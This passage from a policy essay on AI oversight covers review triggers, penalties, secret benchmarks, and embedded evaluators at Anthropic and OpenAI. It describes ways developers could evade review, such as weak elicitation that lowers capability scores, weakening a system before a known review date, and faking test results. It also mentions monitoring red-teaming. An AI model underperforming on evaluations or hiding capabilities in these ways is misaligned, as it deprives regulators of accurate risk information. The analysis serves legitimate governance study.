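The developer in the earlier example used reasoning training to cut its compute from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the model has a true level of 72 and is dangerous.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, and ten are dangerous. A dozen models use more than 10^26 FLOP, and seven of those are dangerous. Another 40 use between 10^25 and 10^26. Two of these have a true level of 72, including this developer's model, while 30 have a level of 62 and eight are much weaker. Below 10^25, there are 21 models distilled from models above 10^26, and one of them is dangerous. (All of these figures are invented.)

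| Models that need a full review | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models reviewed | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Also those above 10^25 that score at least 66 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Also those distilled from a model above 10^26 | 10 | 28 | 38 |

The short test has a 98% chance of catching this developer. It finds two additional dangerous models but adds three unnecessary reviews, and 40 developers have to take it. Including every distilled model finds one additional dangerous model but adds 20 unnecessary reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra model could do and how long a review takes. Twenty extra reviews are a minor nuisance if each means filing a short report, but if each delays a release by a month, a regulator would do better to give the distilled models the short test first.

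The result also depends on honest testing. If weak elicitation lowered the developer's average score from 72 to 60, the test would catch it only about 2% of the time. The compute threshold would miss it too, so the regulator would need another trigger that didn't depend on the score. A combined rule works best when a developer can't avoid all of its triggers with the same trick.

### Reviews at fixed dates

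A rule can also require reviews on a schedule, whether or not the developer thinks its models have changed. The developer then can't postpone a review by calling a model experimental, keeping it internal or declining to make a finding. How often reviews should happen depends on how quickly the models improve. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the regulator will accept a gain of at most 50% between reviews, the longest safe interval is:

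interval = d × log2(1.5) = 0.585 × d

A capability that doubles every three months would need a review about every seven weeks, while one that doubles every 14.6 months could go more than eight months between reviews. If every capability were reviewed on the same dates, some reviews would come too late and others would be unnecessary.

Frequent reporting deadlines can be expensive. In 2011, the European Commission proposed abolishing quarterly reports for listed companies, which could save up to €573 million a year in publication costs alone. It argued that investors didn't need the reports for protection because companies already had to disclose price-sensitive information promptly. The EU dropped the requirement in 2013. Fixed deadlines are more useful for AI than for company reporting because a developer may not notice that its system has become dangerous until someone tests it.

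A developer could also prepare for a known review date by switching off tools or running fewer copies. Perry similarly moved its Rubicon shares to banks and took them back just before the vote. To prevent this, the regulator could require tests of the most capable setup used since the last review, or choose the date at random. The other triggers should still apply between scheduled reviews, so that a large improvement made the day after one doesn't go unreviewed until the next.

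### Duties for the whole company

California and New York already base some duties on a company's revenue, but only if the company also trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A regulator could instead supervise any company whose total AI training or research spending passes a set amount. Under a per-model threshold of 10^26, a company could train ten models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and avoid review, even though its total would be four times the threshold. Company-wide duties could also cover internal models, new tools and extra copies without anyone having to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

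A company's total training compute could include a lot of harmless work. For example, 600 advertising models trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each would add up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting only general-purpose models would exclude most of this, though companies would argue about which models were general-purpose. A company could also divide its work among subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count affiliates together, as California's revenue test does.

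Company size is a poor guide to danger when a small developer can build on someone else's model. A start-up that improved an open-weight model might have little revenue and a small research budget, so it would escape a company-based rule. Regulators would still need model-based triggers for these cases.

Lower model thresholds, however, would burden small companies most. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as an advantage of high thresholds. A regulator can limit the burden by requiring only a brief notice at the lowest threshold, a short test above that, and a full review only after a worrying result. Smaller steps in the requirements would also give developers less reason to stop just below any one threshold. Exempting small companies altogether would let a start-up with a dangerous model avoid review,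 so giving them simpler forms and help with the cost of testing would be safer.

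## Who should measure, and what makes evasion unprofitable?

Even a well-designed trigger fails if companies can profit by misreporting what it measures. A regulator can raise the penalty or make cheating easier to detect. Developers do most of their own testing, so regulators most need evidence that developers don't control.

### When does evasion pay?

An investor who cares only about money will obey a disclosure rule if:

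chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Elon Musk allegedly saved $150 million by disclosing his Twitter stake late, and the penalty was $1.5 million. Even if he had been certain that the SEC would catch him, he would have come out $148.5 million ahead, so better detection alone could not have deterred him. To make late filing unprofitable, the penalty would have had to exceed $150 million if the SEC caught every late filer, $300 million if it caught half, and $1.5 billion if it caught one in ten.

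Making investors repay the gain deters evasion only if they are certain to be caught. An investor with an even chance of escaping keeps the gain half the time, so the SEC would have to add a fine of more than $150 million to the repayment to make evasion unprofitable.

The condition leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lawsuits from people who sold too cheaply, all of which make evasion less attractive. It also barely covers honest mistakes. A larger penalty would not have deterred Francis Rondeau if, as he said, he didn't know about the 5% rule.

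### What are a few weeks worth to an AI developer?

A developer gains most from evasion if a review would delay a release. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add $3 billion a year, half of it profit. Releasing the model four weeks earlier would then be worth about $115 million in profit. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which would not deter this developer even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, which would deter it if the chance of detection were above 38% and the Commission imposed the full amount.

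But neither law makes a developer wait for approval, so reporting late does not necessarily let it release sooner. The developer would gain four weeks only by skipping required work, such as the risk assessment under EU law. If it did the work and only reported late, it would gain little besides privacy.

The gain is harder to estimate in money when a developer uses a model internally. If the model speeds up research, a month's head start could be worth much more than a month's sales. A regulator could set the penalty in time rather than money, by taking a model off the market for longer than the developer gained. If officials catch one violation in four, a developer that gained four weeks would have to lose more than 16 weeks for evasion to be unprofitable.

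The EU can already restrict access to models. But customers would then lose access, and officials may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on. The developer could also keep using it internally unless the order covered that.

### When does it help to keep the criteria secret?

A developer that doesn't know where a threshold is can't deliberately stop just below it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, work out when hiding the criteria reduces gaming. In their model, an employee has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the employee can neglect the harder one, but if the employee knows only that one task will count for more, and not which, neglecting either is risky.

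Suppose a regulator wants a developer to improve its safeguards against both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the developer can make ten points of improvement in total. The regulator will grade only one kind of safeguard, and will toss a coin to choose which after the work is finished. A developer that puts everything into cyber safeguards gets either ten points or none. If it divides its effort equally, it gets five either way. Both approaches average five points, so a developer that dislikes risk will divide its effort.

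A developer that cares only about its average outcome would put all its effort into whichever safeguard was even slightly easier to improve. Secrecy therefore works only if the developer dislikes risk. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is more likely to help when neither task is much easier than the other, when strong performance on one can't make up for weak performance on the other, and when the measurements are precise or their errors tend to move together. Even then, the employer has to compensate the employee for the extra risk.

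### Can a test work if the developer can cheat?

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, assume that a company knows exactly how the test works and can secretly falsify its inputs, at a cost. They find that the best test sets a stricter standard than the one the tester cares about. It also gives some companies that fall short a chance of passing, so that they don't cheat.

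Suppose a regulator wants to review every model with a true level of 70 or more. Escaping review is worth $20 million to a developer, and lowering a model's score costs $1 million per point, perhaps spent on concealment. If the review threshold is 70, developers can profitably fake the score of any model below 90. If the threshold is 50, faking the score of a model at 70 or above costs at least $20 million, so developers gain nothing by doing it. Developers of harmless models between 50 and 70 would still fake their scores, which spares the regulator unnecessary reviews.

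If the test can't distinguish models below 60, the regulator can't move the threshold that far. With a threshold of 60, the developer of a model at 75 would spend $15 million to gain $20 million, a profit of $5 million. The regulator could remove this incentive by excusing from review a random quarter of the models that honestly score 75. An honest score would then also be worth $5 million on average, and the regulator would review three-quarters of these models instead of none. The chance of being excused would have to fall as scores rise, from 50% at 70 to zero at 80.

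Few governments would knowingly excuse a dangerous model by lottery, and they shouldn't if one model could cause a catastrophe. Raising the cost of cheating is safer. If cheating cost $2 million a point, a threshold of 60 would deter every developer whose model scores 70 or above, without a lottery. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that technology for detecting falsification improves the best test.

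Their result assumes that the regulator can commit to the test in advance and knows roughly what cheating costs. It also assumes that developers know how capable their AI models are, which they often don't. A test designed to deter cheating won't correct a developer's honest underestimate.

### What does this mean for the classified US benchmark?

Under Executive Order 14409, US officials keep secret the level of cyber capability at which a model qualifies for voluntary review. Developers have some reason to avoid qualifying, because a model that qualifies is a strong candidate for export controls, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Secrecy also makes it harder to train a model to fail particular questions.

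The benchmark meets few of the conditions in Ederer and colleagues' model. The employee in that model knows both possible sets of criteria but not which will apply. Developers, by contrast, may not know what the government counts as an advanced cyber capability, so they can't easily plan for every possibility. The benchmark also covers only cybersecurity, so it gives developers no reason to balance cybersecurity against, say, biological risks.

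Developers may also learn roughly where the line is, because they can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If the line could be anywhere on a 100-point scale, each yes-or-no answer could halve the possible range, and five answers could narrow it to about three points. In practice, developers would learn more slowly, because they won't always have a model near the middle of the remaining range or know where their models fall on the government's scale. A company with many models would still learn faster than a start-up with one.

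Large companies also had a head start on the review procedure. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework to a selected group of companies and largely excluded smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat two companies alike. WSGR Data Advisor expects the process to work more like a classified intelligence function than a public rule.

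There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, but only a weak one for hiding the procedure. Learner drivers know which skills they need for their test but not the examiner's route. Similarly, the government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the level of danger that concerns it, its deadlines and the number of models it has reviewed without telling developers which questions to fail.

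### Who should run the tests?

A developer knows its own model best and can test it most cheaply, but its mistakes may go unnoticed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in a February risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error did not change METR's view of the risk, but readers of the public report could not have found it.

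A developer that pays an outside evaluator can hire a more lenient one next time. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered.

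METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies supply access and computing, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. It based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, so it was mostly checking Anthropic's measurements instead of making its own. Anthropic could also edit the published summary.

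### What can embedded evaluators see and publish?

Embedded evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the model also can't judge the company's monitoring. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities.

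In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a METR team, which has six members according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks.

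OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks. The table compares three of the arrangements. Apollo's terms are as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's are from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

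| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in set categories, as judged by Anthropic | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
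| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to use what staff say | No results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers the promise unmet but welcomes the pilot, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

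The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in the table, because reviews tied to a release also miss those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the management team will see them, but the public will not.

More access can also lead to more redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company redacted nothing. Anthropic redacted heavily later, when METR used much more private data to assess the pace of the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. The public learned more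 from the second review, despite the redactions.

An independent reviewer could judge whether each redaction is justified. In March, METR (2026) examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risks. It thought four were labeled accurately and suggested a more precise label for the fifth. It also concluded that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without greatly improving public understanding. Under the October terms, Anthropic decides for itself which information falls into a protected category.

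Companies also choose their evaluators, and evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies. The worry about leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

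### What can a government add?

A government can demand access that an evaluator would have to negotiate, but only if the law gives it that power. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The European Commission, by contrast, can now evaluate models under the EU AI Act whether or not developers volunteer.

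Governments have weaknesses as evaluators too. They may have too few specialists, and they can be as secretive as companies. The National Security Agency conducts cyber operations, so it might want early access to a powerful model for reasons other than safety.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to combine the two. A public body could assign evaluators to developers, pay them from a charge on the whole industry, and recheck some of their work. The law would guarantee the evaluators access, and the public body would settle disputes about redactions. Rechecking a capability test is harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, because the second team needs the same version of the model, the same tools and as much computing power. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

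### How could officials detect more violations?

Unannounced tests stop a developer from preparing a weaker system for inspection day. If inspectors visit on *n* random dates a year and always recognise a violation, their chance of catching one that lasts four weeks is:

chance of detection = 1 − (48/52)^n

Four visits a year give a 27% chance of catching a violation, and twelve give 62%. The developer that stood to gain $115 million, and faced a $300 million penalty, would need to expect at least seven visits a year before evasion became unprofitable. Inspectors would sometimes miss a violation, so they would have to visit more often than that. They could also sample a model's everyday work, which would make it harder for the model to detect a test.

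Records from data centres would help officials enforce compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so governments could realistically track it. Officials could check developers' reports against cloud companies' logs, or against chip sales records where a developer owns its data centre. Smuggled chips may leave no such records, and a developer could divide a training run among clusters too small to monitor. The paper suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic from a divided run.

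Employees may know things that logs don't record, such as why a manager shortened a training run or chose an easy test. California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade an engineer whose savings are in the company's shares, since a report could lower their value.

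The SEC also pays whistleblowers. If their information leads to penalties and repayments of more than $1 million, they can receive 10–30% of the money. For a $1.5 million penalty like Musk's, the award would be $150,000 to $450,000. If the SEC had recovered the full $150 million, it would have been $15–45 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation would not by itself qualify for an award under the SEC's rules. Low penalties therefore weaken deterrence directly and also make detection less likely, because they leave less money to reward the people most likely to detect a violation.
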